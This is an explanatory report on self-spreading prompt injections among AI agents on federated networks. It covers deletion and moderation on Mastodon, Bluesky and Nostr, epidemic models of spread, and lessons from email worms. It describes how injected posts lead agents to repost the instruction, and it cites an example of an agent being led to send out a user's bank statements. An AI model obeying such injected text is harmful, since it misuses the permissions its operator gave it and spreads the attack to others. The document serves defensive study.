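# Self-Spreading Prompt Injections on Federated Networks Read by AI Agents

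## Federated networks, agents that post, and injected instructions

A federated network is a set of independently run servers that exchange messages through a shared protocol. No one owns the whole network. Email is the most familiar example. The Fediverse is a newer one, made up of servers that run Mastodon, Misskey, Lemmy and other software and exchange posts mainly through the ActivityPub protocol. Bluesky's AT Protocol and Nostr divide the work among machines differently, but no single body controls all the machines in either system.

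These networks have long had automated accounts. *ActivityPub* (Lemmer-Webber, Tallon and colleagues, 2018), the text of the standard, counts bots among the protocol's users, and *Navigating Decentralized Online Social Networks* (Jeong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes whole servers dedicated to them. Most bots follow fixed scripts. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that reads content and takes actions, such as posting, without a person approving each step. People have run such agents in large numbers since early 2026, many with the open-source software OpenClaw.

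A post can contain text written so that an agent's model treats it as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. If the instruction also makes the agent copy it to a place where other agents will read it, the injection is self-propagating, and each transfer from one agent to the next is called a hop. How far the injection could spread and who could stop it depend partly on how the networks carry and remove posts and partly on what agents do with the posts they read.

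### One post and its copies

Suppose Ana has an account on a small Mastodon server and writes a public post. Her app sends it to her outbox, an address on her server. The server saves the post, gives it a unique identifier, looks up the inbox of each of her followers and sends the post there. One follower, Ben, has his account on another server. That server receives the post and saves it in its own database, as Mastodon's documentation describes. Ben then reads that copy, not the one on Ana's server.

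Ben reposts it. His server announces the repost to his followers, including Carla on a third server, which fetches and stores the post even though Ana's server never chose to send it there. The standard also lets a server deliver a public post to every shared inbox it knows of, whether or not anyone there follows the author. Still, the post does not go everywhere. Jeong and colleagues explain that copies collect where there is an audience, while the authoritative version stays on the author's home server.

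When Ana deletes the post, her server removes its copy and sends a Delete message to the others. Under the standard, a receiving server should remove its copy too, but Lemmer-Webber and colleagues add that the protocol cannot enforce this. *The Delete Activity And It's Misconceptions*, a guide on a forum for ActivityPub developers, describes the message as an instruction to clear a cache, valid only when it comes from someone who controls the original. An administrator of another server cannot send it on Ana's behalf.

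Most servers do comply. Fedi.Tips' user guide *How do I delete a post on Mastodon?* says deletion fails outright in "a small number of cases", such as when a server is not working properly, and can be delayed when a server has a queue of tasks. But some gaps come from the design. In *Who should I send Delete activities to?*, a developer describes a case like Carla's, in which the people involved later stop following one another, so the author's server has no way to know that the third server holds a copy. Forum software adds another gap through "soft" deletion, which hides a post so that moderators can restore it, as developers describe in *Reconciling ActivityPub Deletes with NodeBB deletion*. A server can also disappear without sending any Delete. The hosting company FediHost (2026) deliberately sends none when a customer cancels, because other servers may record the address as permanently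 dead, which would ruin a planned move to a new host. The closed server's posts can then remain in other servers' caches.

### Who can delete, hide or cut off

Email gives the author the least control. Once the recipient's provider has accepted a message, the copy in the mailbox belongs to the recipient. The "recall" features in some office software generally work only within one organisation's system. The recipient can delete the message, and the provider can divert it to a spam folder or refuse further mail from the sending server, but only for its own customers.

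The same local principle applies to administrators on the Fediverse. "Moderation in Mastodon is always applied locally", according to Mastodon's guide for administrators, so a moderator can act on a remote user only by acting on the local copy. Limiting an account hides its posts from everyone on the server except its followers. Suspending it removes the posts from public view, and the server purges the data after 30 days. An administrator can apply either measure to an entire remote server, and suspending a server (defederation) also severs every follow relationship between the two servers. Administrators can import blocklists, which are shared files of servers that others have found troublesome, but they don't have to, because each server sets its own policies. *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion* (2026) contrasts this arrangement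 with uniform rules from a single corporation.

Defederation has a limit that matters more for agents than for people. It keeps out a suspended server's posts, but unless the administrator changes a setting, users of that server, including agents, can still read the public posts of the server that suspended it.

*Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how Bluesky splits these jobs among several services. Ana's posts would sit in a repository, a signed collection of everything she has published, on a host called a Personal Data Server. A relay gathers updates from all known hosts into one public stream, the "firehose". An App View reads the stream, assembles timelines and reply threads, and supplies them to the app. Separate services called labelers attach judgements such as "spam" to posts, and the App View hides a post or puts a warning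 on it based on those labels.

Ana can delete a post from her repository, and her host can delete what it stores. Other services learn of the deletion through the stream and should stop showing the post. But according to AT Protocol's *Account lifecycles*, a deleted record may survive in an application that copied it earlier and does not check back with the host. Such applications are cheap to run. In July 2024, when Bluesky had 6 million users, keeping a live copy of every repository on the network cost $153 a month.

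AT Protocol's *Accounts* describes account status, including removal, as spreading "hop by hop", with each service adopting the status it receives from the service before it. A relay may also impose its own takedown and pass that on, and every service decides for itself what to redistribute. An account may survive being expelled by its host, because it belongs to an identifier that the user controls. A draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, gives this as the reason users can migrate between hosts.

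In practice Bluesky is more centralised than its design requires. In 2024 its company, Bluesky Social PBC, ran most of the indexing machinery, so a post that it dropped would vanish for most readers, though others were free to build an index that kept it. The company's labeler also applies by default to nearly 40 million users. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) audited that labeler's work during 2025. Human annotators agreed with 83.7% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 labelled posts, but in 1,000 random posts they found about four and a half times as much harmful content as the labeler had. The median delay was 7.1 seconds for the "porn" label and 8.4 days for "rude". The audit did not measure the detection of injections, but they seem closer to the slow cases than the fast ones, because an injection's harm depends on what a reader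 does with the text. Labels take effect in the App View, so an agent that reads the firehose directly would receive posts whether or not a labeler had flagged them.

Nostr has neither home servers nor a common index. Ana's app signs each post with her cryptographic key and sends it to several relays, simple message servers that anyone can run. (They share only the name with Bluesky's relay.) Relays do not pass posts to one another; apps handle all communication between them (*Seeing the Politics of Decentralized Social Media Protocols*, 2025). If one relay refuses an account, the account's owner can use another. Wei and Tyson (2024) found in *Exploring the Nostr Ecosystem* that copying posts across relays makes them more available but adds significant overhead. The extra copies also make posts harder to delete.

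A Nostr user who wants to delete a post publishes a second message asking for its removal. *NIP-09 Event Deletion Request*, the specification for such messages, is optional and states that deletion from all relays and apps is impossible. Relays may also hold different sets of messages at any moment, a drawback that *NostrAgent* (2026), a proposed identity system for agents on Nostr, accepts in exchange for resistance to censorship. Reposts make deletion harder because they can carry the full text of the original. In a debate among Nostr developers, mattn (2026) argued for either making deletion rules mandatory or banning embedded copies, and complained that not all apps follow the existing recommendations.

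| Network | Who can delete a post | Who can only hide it or drop a copy | Who can cut off an account or server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | The recipient and the recipient's provider | Spam filters | Each provider, for its own customers |
| ActivityPub | The author and the author's server; others should follow | Every other server, for its own users | The home server can close an account; any server can block an account or server for its own users |
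| AT Protocol | The author and the author's host; others should follow | Relays, App Views and labelers | The host can close an account; relays and App Views can stop distributing it |
| Nostr | Nobody network-wide; the author can ask | Each relay and each app | Each relay, for itself alone |

### What an agent does with a post

An agent works in a cycle. A program around the language model gathers text: the operator's standing instructions, the current task, notes from earlier sessions and new material such as the latest posts in a feed. The model receives this text as one sequence and generates a continuation, which may be an answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to publish a reply. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the sequence and runs the model again. Many agents also save notes to a file because the model does not remember earlier sessions.

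If an agent stores an injected instruction in its notes, the text can return in a later session, even after the author, the host and every server have deleted the post. Only the agent's operator, the person or company that runs it, can find and remove that copy.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares prompt injection to phishing, with a model as the target instead of a person. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to handle overnight email, and a message from an attacker leads the agent to send out the user's bank statements. The attacker can do this with text alone, without a password or a flaw in the mail software to exploit, because the agent already has permission to read the mailbox and send messages.

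Databases face a similar problem when an attacker types a command into a form field meant for a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own commands separately from the user's text, so that the database never executes that text. Language models have no such separation. This is the central point of *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, in which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the usual defences try to impose a distinction between instruction and data on "a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the explanation that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", where a token is a word or part of one. The NCSC considers it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this.

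Developers mark the boundaries by labeling each part of the sequence with its role: system instructions, the user's request, or tool output such as a web page. They also train models to give some roles more authority than others. This helps, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that labels, delimiters and written warnings "do not create a hard security boundary", because the model still has to interpret them.

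*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examines where that interpretation goes wrong. A model that obeys a web page might have recognised the page as data but disregarded the ranking of roles, or it might have mistaken the page's text for instructions from someone with authority. The model's output alone does not show which happened. The paper therefore uses a diagnostic attack that could succeed only if the model mistook who was speaking. The attack succeeded, and the degree of confusion also predicted the success of ordinary injections against agents. If the paper is right, further training in which role to obey will not be enough while models misjudge which role is speaking.

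The same paper cites work in which human testers and adaptive attacks reached success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect scores on standard tests. An adaptive attacker can revise the text after each failure until it works on one particular system. A post that travels from agent to agent meets many models with different instructions and tools, and it has to work unchanged on enough of them to keep spreading. Its success rate per reader could therefore be far lower, but experiments are needed to measure the difference.

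### Three conditions for spread

A self-propagating injection needs agents that read posts by strangers, follow instructions in those posts, and write where other agents read.

An agent that reads only its operator's files does not meet the reading condition. One that reads only accounts its operator follows is safer than one that searches the whole network, but reposts can still expose it to strangers' text. Whether an agent follows the injected instruction depends on the model, the safeguards around it and the task. To spread the injection, the agent must also carry out the instruction in full. An agent that summarises the post in its own words may obey part of the injection but omit the text that would affect the next reader.

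An injection spreads only if the agent that reads it can also post where other agents will read it. An agent that can read but not post can still harm its operator, but it cannot pass the injection on. Neither can an agent that posts where only people read, which may describe much of Mastodon. On networks built for agents, such as Moltbook, a centrally run site launched in January 2026, and Clawstr, which uses Nostr, an agent's readers are largely other agents. The reproduction number, which is the average number of further agents that each infected agent infects, therefore depends on the network's population as much as on the model.

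An ordinary Mastodon repost points back to the original, so when the author's Delete arrives, it can also remove the repost. If the agent instead publishes the text as a new post, that post has its own identifier and owner, and the first author's Delete doesn't apply to it. Bluesky makes the same distinction between a repost, which is a pointer, and a new record in the agent's own repository. In a chain of new posts, administrators would have to remove a separate original at every hop, possibly on servers whose administrators have never heard of the first post.

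A conventional computer worm copies its code to another machine and runs it there, usually through a flaw that the software's maker can repair. Researchers have also built worms that use language models to choose their attacks and run those models on the machines they capture. A self-propagating injection installs no code and moves no model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The agent stays on its operator's machine and uses permissions the operator gave it. There is therefore no single flaw to patch, but the operator can still switch the agent off. The owner of a machine controlled by a worm may find it much harder to stop the worm.

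Jeong and colleagues report that spam on federated networks typically comes from rogue servers, some of them abandoned servers that spammers have taken over. The spammer sends every copy, so blocking those servers stops the spam, at least until the spammer finds new ones. A self-propagating injection causes the agents that read it to post more copies. These later copies come from accounts that may have real followers and a clean record, and blocking the first account does not stop them.

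Spam and a self-spreading injection can look alike from outside. Twenty accounts that post the same text might belong to one spammer, or to twenty operators whose agents copied it from one another. To tell which, an investigator has to establish whether each agent read an earlier copy before posting its own, and the public record of posts rarely includes what an agent read.

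## What epidemic models say about spread and containment

### Calculating R

For a self-propagating injection, the reproduction number is the product of three quantities:

R = c × s × p

Here c is the number of agents that read each repost, s is the share of those agents that are susceptible, and p is the chance that a susceptible agent copies the text to a place where other agents will read it. Suppose 60 agents read each repost, half of them are susceptible, and one in ten of those copies it. Then R = 60 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 3. One copy leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27, until agents that haven't read the injection start to run out.

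To stop the growth, defenders have to bring R down to 1. If operators make a fraction f of the susceptible agents resistant, R falls from 3 to 3 × (1 − f), which equals 1 when f is two thirds. In general, the required fraction is 1 − 1/R, where R is the starting value. If servers limit the accounts involved so that each repost reaches 30 agents instead of 60, the starting R is 1.5. The injection still spreads, but operators need to make only one third of the susceptible agents resistant, half as many as before.

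An injection with R below 1 can still do damage. Each starting copy leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) copies, including itself, so an attacker who posts 1,000 copies of a text with R = 0.9 ends up with about 10,000. When R is above 1, many chains still die out by chance. If the number of new copies each copy produces follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, a single post with R = 1.5 dies out about 42% of the time. One injection that failed to spread is therefore weak evidence that the next will fail too.

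### Thresholds and hubs

According to Moore, Shannon and colleagues in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Kephart and White modelled computer viruses on random networks in 1991 and showed that limited defences work as long as the infection rate stays below a critical threshold. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) compared theory with incidents in a large population of PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in incidents, partly because many were below the threshold. Even the successful ones spread more slowly than exponentially, which the paper attributes to people exchanging software locally.

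Kephart, White and Chess (1993), in *Computers and epidemiology*, also found that central reporting and response within an organisation is a very effective defence. A company with a thousand agents could do this for its own, but nobody can do it for all the agents on a federated network.

*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) models infection in networks where a few nodes (hubs) have enormous numbers of links, as on the internet. A healthy node catches the infection from infected neighbours at one rate, recovers at another, and can then catch it again. The infection rate divided by the recovery rate is the spreading rate, λ. In a random network, where every node has about k links, the infection dies out when λ is below roughly 1/k. In a scale-free network, this threshold falls toward zero as the network grows.

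An infection spreads along links, so it is more likely to reach a given hub than a given account with few links. In a network where 9,900 accounts have 10 links each and 100 have 1,000 each, the average account has about 20 links. But the account at the end of a randomly chosen link has about 507 on average. The spread depends on this second average, which keeps rising as a scale-free network grows because larger networks have larger hubs.

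Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that even without an epidemic threshold, an infection with a low spreading rate persists in only a tiny part of the network. For their simulated networks, which averaged 6 links per node, the share of infected nodes is approximately 2e^(−1/(3λ)), where λ is the spreading rate. At λ = 0.1, about 7% of nodes are infected, whereas the infection would die out on an evenly connected network of the same density. At λ = 0.05, the share is about a quarter of 1%. This low-level persistence resembled the record of 814 real computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Boot and macro viruses had a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months, although antivirus software usually became available within days or weeks of the first report.

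*Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* (Boguñá, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani) proves that the result holds whether hubs tend to link to one another or avoid one another. The result does depend on how extreme the hubs are, and any finite network has a threshold, even if it is low. For social networks, the most doubtful assumption is that links run both ways. An account with a million readers that reads nobody cannot catch an injection from a post. Hubs lower the threshold much less if the accounts with many readers don't also read many other accounts.

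*Email networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Newman, Forrest and Balthrop, 2002) uses real data on one-way links. It reconstructs a network of 16,881 users at a university from their address books, with a link from one person to another if the first had the second's address. Only about a quarter of the users had address books, but people with large ones also tended to appear in many others. In the worst case, where every recipient passed the virus to everyone in their address book, an outbreak reached about 54% of users. Many of these users had no address book and so could not pass the virus on, much like agents that can read but not post.

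They then removed users from the network to represent protection. Removing them at random, which is roughly how antivirus software is distributed, barely reduced the largest possible outbreak. When they removed users with the largest address books first, the outbreak became negligible after they had removed about 10% of users. This network was not scale-free, since very large address books were rarer than a power law predicts, so targeted protection can work without the extreme hubs of the 2001 model. *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks*, which did find a scale-free pattern, also recommends closer monitoring of hub addresses.

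A defender has to know which hubs matter, though. *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* points out that a virus that uses address books spreads over a different network from one that looks for addresses elsewhere on the machine. Similarly, agents that read the accounts they follow, agents that search by topic and agents that read replies to their own posts would be on three different networks. Protecting the most-followed accounts might do little to stop spread on the other two.

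### How fast and how widely to block

In July 2001 the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. Moore and colleagues simulated a similar worm to find how quickly defenders would have to react to keep infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after a day. They compared blocking the addresses of infected machines with filtering out messages containing the worm's code. Under ideal conditions, with every machine taking part and learning of each infection at the same moment, address blocking had to begin within 20 minutes of each infection. Content filtering could begin as late as two hours, because a single description of the worm was enough to block every copy.

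The 20 minutes is roughly the average time an infected machine took to find a vulnerable one. It tried 10 random addresses a second, and about 360,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines. Blocking each infected machine in less than 20 minutes kept R below 1. If an agent's repost instead led to three more copies, spread evenly over a day, blocking each reposting account within eight hours would bring R down to 1. But posts tend to get their readers early, so the real deadline would be shorter, and on a network of agents it could be very short. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that half of the posts that received a comment got the first one within 24 seconds.

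Human administrators do not work at that speed. Moore and colleagues report that during Code-Red, administrators could not routinely intervene within 24 hours, and it took sixteen days to eliminate the underlying flaw from most infected machines. Filtering the text of an injection would give administrators more time than blocking a list of accounts, provided that the text stayed the same.

How widely traffic was filtered mattered as much as how quickly filtering began. Moore and colleagues ran a second simulation on a map of real internet routes, again with a two-hour reaction time. The worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines when 75% of customer networks filtered traffic at their own borders. It infected fewer than 5% when the 40 largest internet providers filtered everything they carried, because those providers also carry traffic between other networks. But filtering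 by the top 100 providers, which covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, could not keep infections below 18% when the worm was ten times as fast.

The Fediverse and Nostr have no equivalent of those large providers, so anyone who filters an injection there is in the position of a customer network. Bluesky's relay and App View are closer to the large providers.

### Where the Fediverse's users are

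The Fediverse has some large servers, whose administrators could do more than most to contain an outbreak. *Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (Raman, Joglekar and colleagues, 2019) tracked 4,328 servers, nearly all running Mastodon, from April 2017 to July 2018. The top 5% held 90.6% of users and 94.8% of posts. (The paper's summary gives a much lower concentration, with almost half of users on 10% of servers, which is hard to reconcile with the 90.6% figure.) An outage at ten servers could have removed 62.69% of all posts.

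*Federating Governance* (2026) collected data on 6,660 Mastodon servers in August 2024 and found a similar heavy-tailed distribution of sizes, with a few very large servers and many small ones. It left out mastodon.social, the default server, because of its exceptional size, so the real distribution was even more lopsided.

The tracking site arewedecentralizedyet.online measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each host's percentage share of users. Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the chance that two randomly chosen users have the same host. If one server had half of all users and the rest were spread across many small servers, the index would be about 2,500. About a quarter of an injection's hops between random accounts would then stay within one server. The index may not reflect how concentrated agents are, because it counts users, and an operator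 could put a thousand agents on a server with few people.

Concentration helps an injection spread because an agent that reads a large server's timelines sees text from many strangers, which raises c. Raman and colleagues describe a local timeline, which shows all posts written on the server, and a federated timeline, which adds every remote post that the server has retrieved for any of its users. But the server's administrator can remove a post for all those readers at once. If the servers used by 60% of the reading agents filtered an injection with R = 3, R would fall to 1.2. Because that is still above 1, stopping the spread would also take some help from operators or smaller servers.

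Cutting off the source might not be enough either, because copies survive elsewhere. Raman and colleagues tested a scheme in which followers' servers would store and index posts permanently. With the three largest hosting networks offline, it reduced the loss of posts from 70% to 11.4%. They proposed it to keep posts available to users during outages, but it would keep injected posts available too.

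Links between servers are a poor guide to where an injection would spread next. *Fedivertex* (2025), a dataset of Fediverse networks, links two servers if they have interacted even once, so its maps are very dense. Blocks are more informative. *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion* combined data on follows and blocks among 5,413 Mastodon servers over a year. About 932 servers blocked others and 4,848 were blocked, with some in both groups. From one day to the next, 98.6% of relationships between pairs of servers stayed the same, so most blocks look more like standing policy than an emergency response.

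The same paper simulated how information would spread between these groups, and found that it spread more easily from servers that issued blocks than from those that mainly received them. This suggests that an injection posted from a well-regarded server would be harder to contain than one from a server already on blocklists. However, the simulation assumed that a server adopts information from the other group only after enough of its neighbours have. That assumption may be reasonable for rumours among people, but an agent might follow an injected instruction after reading it once. Where no block is in place, injections could therefore spread from poorly regarded servers more easily than the simulation suggests.

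### The shape of Moltbook's network

Moltbook shows how agents connect when they mostly read other agents, though it is little evidence about federated moderation because it has one owner. In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) mapped comments among 39,924 accounts and found a densely connected core of only 343 (0.9%). They then removed accounts in different orders and measured how much of the largest connected group remained.

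| Accounts removed | At random | Those that received comments from the most accounts | Those that commented on the most accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

The pattern resembles Newman and colleagues' result for email, though here 10% is far from enough. Heavy commenters hold the network together more than popular authors do. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found that these are different accounts. They ranked accounts by how actively each commented on others and by how much each attracted comments from active accounts, and the two top-20 lists had no account in common.

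That separation would slow an injection that travels in posts, because the agents most likely to read it would be heavy commenters, whose own posts attract little attention. An injection that travels in comments could spread more easily, since a heavy commenter both reads many threads and writes in them. One account in Sodano and colleagues' data wrote about 121,000 comments, nearly 8% of the total. It's unclear how many agents read such comments. In Holtz's data, 93.5% of comments got no reply, but an agent can read a comment and act on it without leaving a visible trace.

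Removing the hubs also might not contain an injection as well as the table suggests. Sodano and colleagues ignored the direction of comments in this test, and a map of past comments leaves out shared feeds. Holtz found that 67.8% of early posts went to one community called "general". An agent that reads the newest posts there can encounter a stranger's text without a hub relaying it, so deleting the busiest commenters would leave most of that audience in place.

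Still, the audience for a typical post may be small. In the first three and a half days, 94.6% of posts received at least one comment. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) found that in a much larger dataset, exported in March 2026, 69% of posts (465,841 of 673,127) had none. If comments reflect readership, the average c had fallen a lot, while a few prominent posts still reached many agents. Price and colleagues found that the top 1% of accounts received 97% of upvotes.

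### Where agents differ from the models

The formula for R uses a single average for susceptibility, but agents that share a model and software are likely to share weaknesses, and they may also gather in the same places. Suppose 10 agents read each repost, one agent in five is susceptible, and a susceptible agent copies the text 30% of the time. If susceptible agents are spread evenly across the network, R is 0.6 and the injection dies out. If they read mainly one another, R among them is close to 3 and the injection can spread within the group, even though an estimate based on a survey of the whole network would still be 0.6. Shared software can also help defenders, because one update could make a whole group resistant.

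Most epidemic models also assume that each contact carries an independent chance of infection. If an agent has a 5% chance of copying an injection each time it reads one, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 readings is 64%. But if the agent's model reliably rejects that particular text, the twentieth copy is no more dangerous than the first. Flooding a feed with copies would help an attacker in the first case but not in the second. Finding out which case is closer to the truth requires showing each agent the text more than once.

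The assumption that agents mix at random also fails on Moltbook. Price and colleagues found that 63% of commenting accounts stayed within one community and that 46.3% of accounts acted only once. Many registered agents are therefore not active to read posts, and the rest see a narrow selection of them. Local mixing slowed the spread of PC viruses in the early 1990s. On Moltbook, the shared feed works against this effect, and the few accounts that comment across many communities (one did so in 250) could carry a text from one to another.

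Duplicate messages on Moltbook are only weak evidence for the assumption that copies stay unchanged. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages there were exact duplicates and that close paraphrases were rare. But seven templates accounted for almost half of those duplicates, and several of the templates were advertisements for cryptocurrency. The same operators may have posted these messages repeatedly, in which case they are not evidence of whether one agent copies text it has read from another.

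If agents reword what they copy, some versions will no longer work on the next reader. If only half of the copies still work, R halves. But rewording also weakens content filtering, the best defence in Moore and colleagues' simulations. They note that if every infected machine sent a different version of a worm, content filtering would do no better than blocking addresses one by one. For their worm, that would cut the time available to respond from two hours to 20 minutes.

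## Email worms and how they were stopped

Email provides the longest record of how self-copying messages spread on a network without a central moderator. The outbreaks of Christmas Tree EXEC (1987), Melissa (1999), ILOVEYOU (2000) and Mydoom (2004) mark its main stages. In each outbreak, a person had to open or run something before the message could send copies of itself.

### From Christmas Tree EXEC to Mydoom

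In December 1987 a student in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, West Germany, wrote a program that drew a Christmas tree on the screen, as a greeting for friends at the university. When a recipient ran the program, it also looked up that person's contacts in two files and sent itself to all of them. Virus Bulletin (1990) dates the first known infection to 9 December and traces the program's route from the European academic network EARN to its American counterpart, BITNET, and then to IBM's private network, VNet.

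According to Virus Bulletin, VNet came to a standstill on 17 December. But a news item of 12 December, reprinted in Online Today's *Computer Virus Epidemic 1987-1991*, describes jams of up to 90 minutes at IBM plants on 11 December, so the later date is either wrong or refers to a second disruption. Steve White, who later worked with Kephart on models of virus spread, was one of the IBM employees who looked at the tree. According to Time, it was too late to save the mail system by the time someone gave a warning over the loudspeakers. Because IBM owned the network, it could switch off links between terminals for a while, then install a filter and stop employees from sending programs across the network. Capek, Chess and colleagues (2003), including White, describe the same worm clogging corporate and university networks worldwide.

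On 21 December 1987, Ross Patterson explained that the worm could not have spread on the internet of the time because it needed many identical systems, a way to deliver an unsolicited file ready to run, and a good list of targets on each user's account. Frantz (1999) revisited this explanation eleven years later in *Melissa won't be at the Mozilla.org party* and found it ironic, because Windows, Word and Outlook by then supplied all three.

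Melissa arrived as a Word document, usually from someone the recipient knew. If the recipient opened the document and allowed its macros (small programs inside a document) to run, Melissa mailed itself to the first 50 entries in every Outlook address book it could read. Some entries were mailing lists, so one infected computer could send it to far more than 50 people. CERT/CC (1999), the security incident coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, began receiving reports on the afternoon of Friday, 26 March. By Monday the virus had reached more than 100,000 computers at more than 300 organisations, according to *Information Security* (1999), testimony from the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress. One company with 500 employees received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes.

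The weekend gave defenders time to warn people about the Melissa virus. Vatis (1999) told Congress in *Melissa Macro Virus* that the FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center, which he directed, sent out a warning just after midnight on the first night. On Sunday it issued a press release so that people would hear about the virus before they opened their mail at work. Vatis credits this publicity, along with warnings from CERT/CC and others, with limiting the damage.

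ILOVEYOU appeared on Thursday, 4 May 2000, and sent itself to everyone in the user's address book. Its attachment was a script, a short program that Windows would run when the user opened it. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000) reports that it spread much faster than Melissa because it arrived on a working day and sent itself to more addresses. If a worm sends itself to 50 addresses, R, the average number of further infections from each infection, reaches 1 when one recipient in 50 opens the attachment, while with 500 addresses one in 500 is enough.

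By 6 p.m. on the first day, CERT/CC had reports covering more than 420,000 machines. Four days later the total was just over 500,000 (CERT/CC, 2000), so most of the reported spread happened within a day.

A private information-sharing group for American banks reacted first, spotting the worm at 3 a.m. Eastern time and alerting its members at once, according to Government Executive's *Watchdog criticizes federal response to e-mail virus* (2000). Vatis's centre heard of the worm from an industry source at 5:45 a.m. but spent two hours trying to confirm it. The delay was understandable, since antivirus companies were identifying 20 to 30 new viruses a day and most never became serious threats. The centre posted a brief notice at 11 a.m. and advice on what to do at 10 p.m. Of the 20 federal agencies that GAO interviewed, 12 first learned of the worm from their own users and only two from the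 government's incident response centre. Thirteen of the 20 had widespread infections.

Mydoom appeared on Monday, 26 January 2004, often disguised as a notice that a message had not been delivered. The recipient still had to open the attachment. Mydoom then collected addresses from files all over the machine and sent the mail with its own software instead of Outlook. At its peak, the mail-scanning company MessageLabs found it in about one of every 12 messages. Antivirus companies and mail scanners responded within hours, ahead of any government alert. Infected machines also attacked the website of SCO, a software company, and knocked it offline on 1 February. The author had programmed the worm to stop spreading on 12 February, so its decline is weak evidence that any defence worked.

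Melissa, ILOVEYOU and Mydoom all kept spreading after their outbreaks ended. A new form of Melissa was still spreading on 24 May 1999. A CERT summary carried by LWN, a Linux news site, described an ILOVEYOU variant in circulation in November 2000. In 2019, researchers at Palo Alto Networks still found Mydoom in about 1% of the emails with malicious attachments they examined. After containment, the worms persisted at low levels, much as Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found in older virus records.

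### Counts and costs

Figures for how many machines Melissa infected differ by more than a factor of ten. CERT/CC had first-hand reports of more than 100,000. Vatis, citing CERT/CC, gave a lower figure of 81,285 at 233 organisations, although his count was two weeks more recent. Both counts include only what organisations chose to report. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of "Melissa" Computer Virus Pleads Guilty to State and Federal Charges* (1999), in which prosecutors announced the conviction, gives a figure of more than one million.

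The cost estimates are even less reliable. When Congress asked two months after the outbreak how much damage Melissa had done, GAO (1999) could cite only CERT/CC's counts of affected machines and organisations. The virus's author, David Smith, accepted a figure of more than $80 million in his plea agreement, according to the Associated Press' *'Melissa' Virus Creator Sentenced to Prison*. The Irish Times' *Creator of Melissa virus jailed for 20 months* gives $1.2 billion. Both sides in the case at least agreed on the $80 million figure, but it was a term of the plea deal rather than a measurement of the damage.

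Early estimates of the damage from ILOVEYOU ranged from $100 million to over $10 billion. GAO declined to endorse any of them, because lost productivity is hard to measure and companies rarely disclose their full losses. It did document that the Department of Labor spent more than 2,800 hours on recovery, and that email was disrupted for as long as six days in some offices of the Department of Health and Human Services, which received about 3 million copies. A day into the outbreak, the University of Queensland (2000) also identified detection, removal and recovery as the main cost. The often-cited figure of about $38 billion for Mydoom originated with mi2g, a British consultancy whose estimates other security specialists disputed.

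These numbers can't support a forecast of what an outbreak among agents would cost. The hours of cleanup are a better guide, because somebody would have to do similar work for each affected agent.

### What ended an outbreak and what prevented the next

| Response | Effect on the current outbreak | Effect on the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Filters at mail servers | Stopped known versions | Small, while filters matched particular messages |
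| Antivirus signatures | Stopped known versions and cleaned machines | Small against a new worm |
| Disconnection | Stopped spread at once, along with ordinary mail | None |
| Safer defaults in programs | Helped only where they were already on | Closed the route the last worm had used |
| Prosecution | None | No visible deterrence |

Filters, signatures and disconnection were mainly responsible for ending outbreaks. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because organisations used them together while users were also learning not to open the attachment.

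The quickest defense was to disconnect email, because this required no knowledge of the worm. During Melissa, the Marine Corps halted email between its bases and the Department of Veterans Affairs took its system offline. Microsoft restricted its own email, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). But disconnecting email also blocked warnings sent through it. During ILOVEYOU, NASA had trouble reaching its staff once email was down, and officials admitted that they rarely tested the backup channels.

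Filters let ordinary mail through but depended on the message staying the same. In its Melissa FAQ, CERT/CC (1999) said pattern matching was "very effective as a short-term fix" but would fail as soon as the virus changed. ILOVEYOU changed within days. The Defense Department identified at least 14 versions, some of which passed filters set up for the original, and one of the more destructive ones was disguised as a virus warning. Filters that looked at the whole message would have caught more, but CERT/CC warned that busy mail servers might not have the processing power. Some agencies' filters were too broad and blocked every message that mentioned the worm by name, including instructions for dealing with it.

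Antivirus signatures had the same weakness, and customers could also face delays in getting them. The Department of Agriculture could not get the update for ILOVEYOU until after 1 p.m., partly because the vendor's other customers all wanted it too. Parts of the Treasury then had to install updates by hand.

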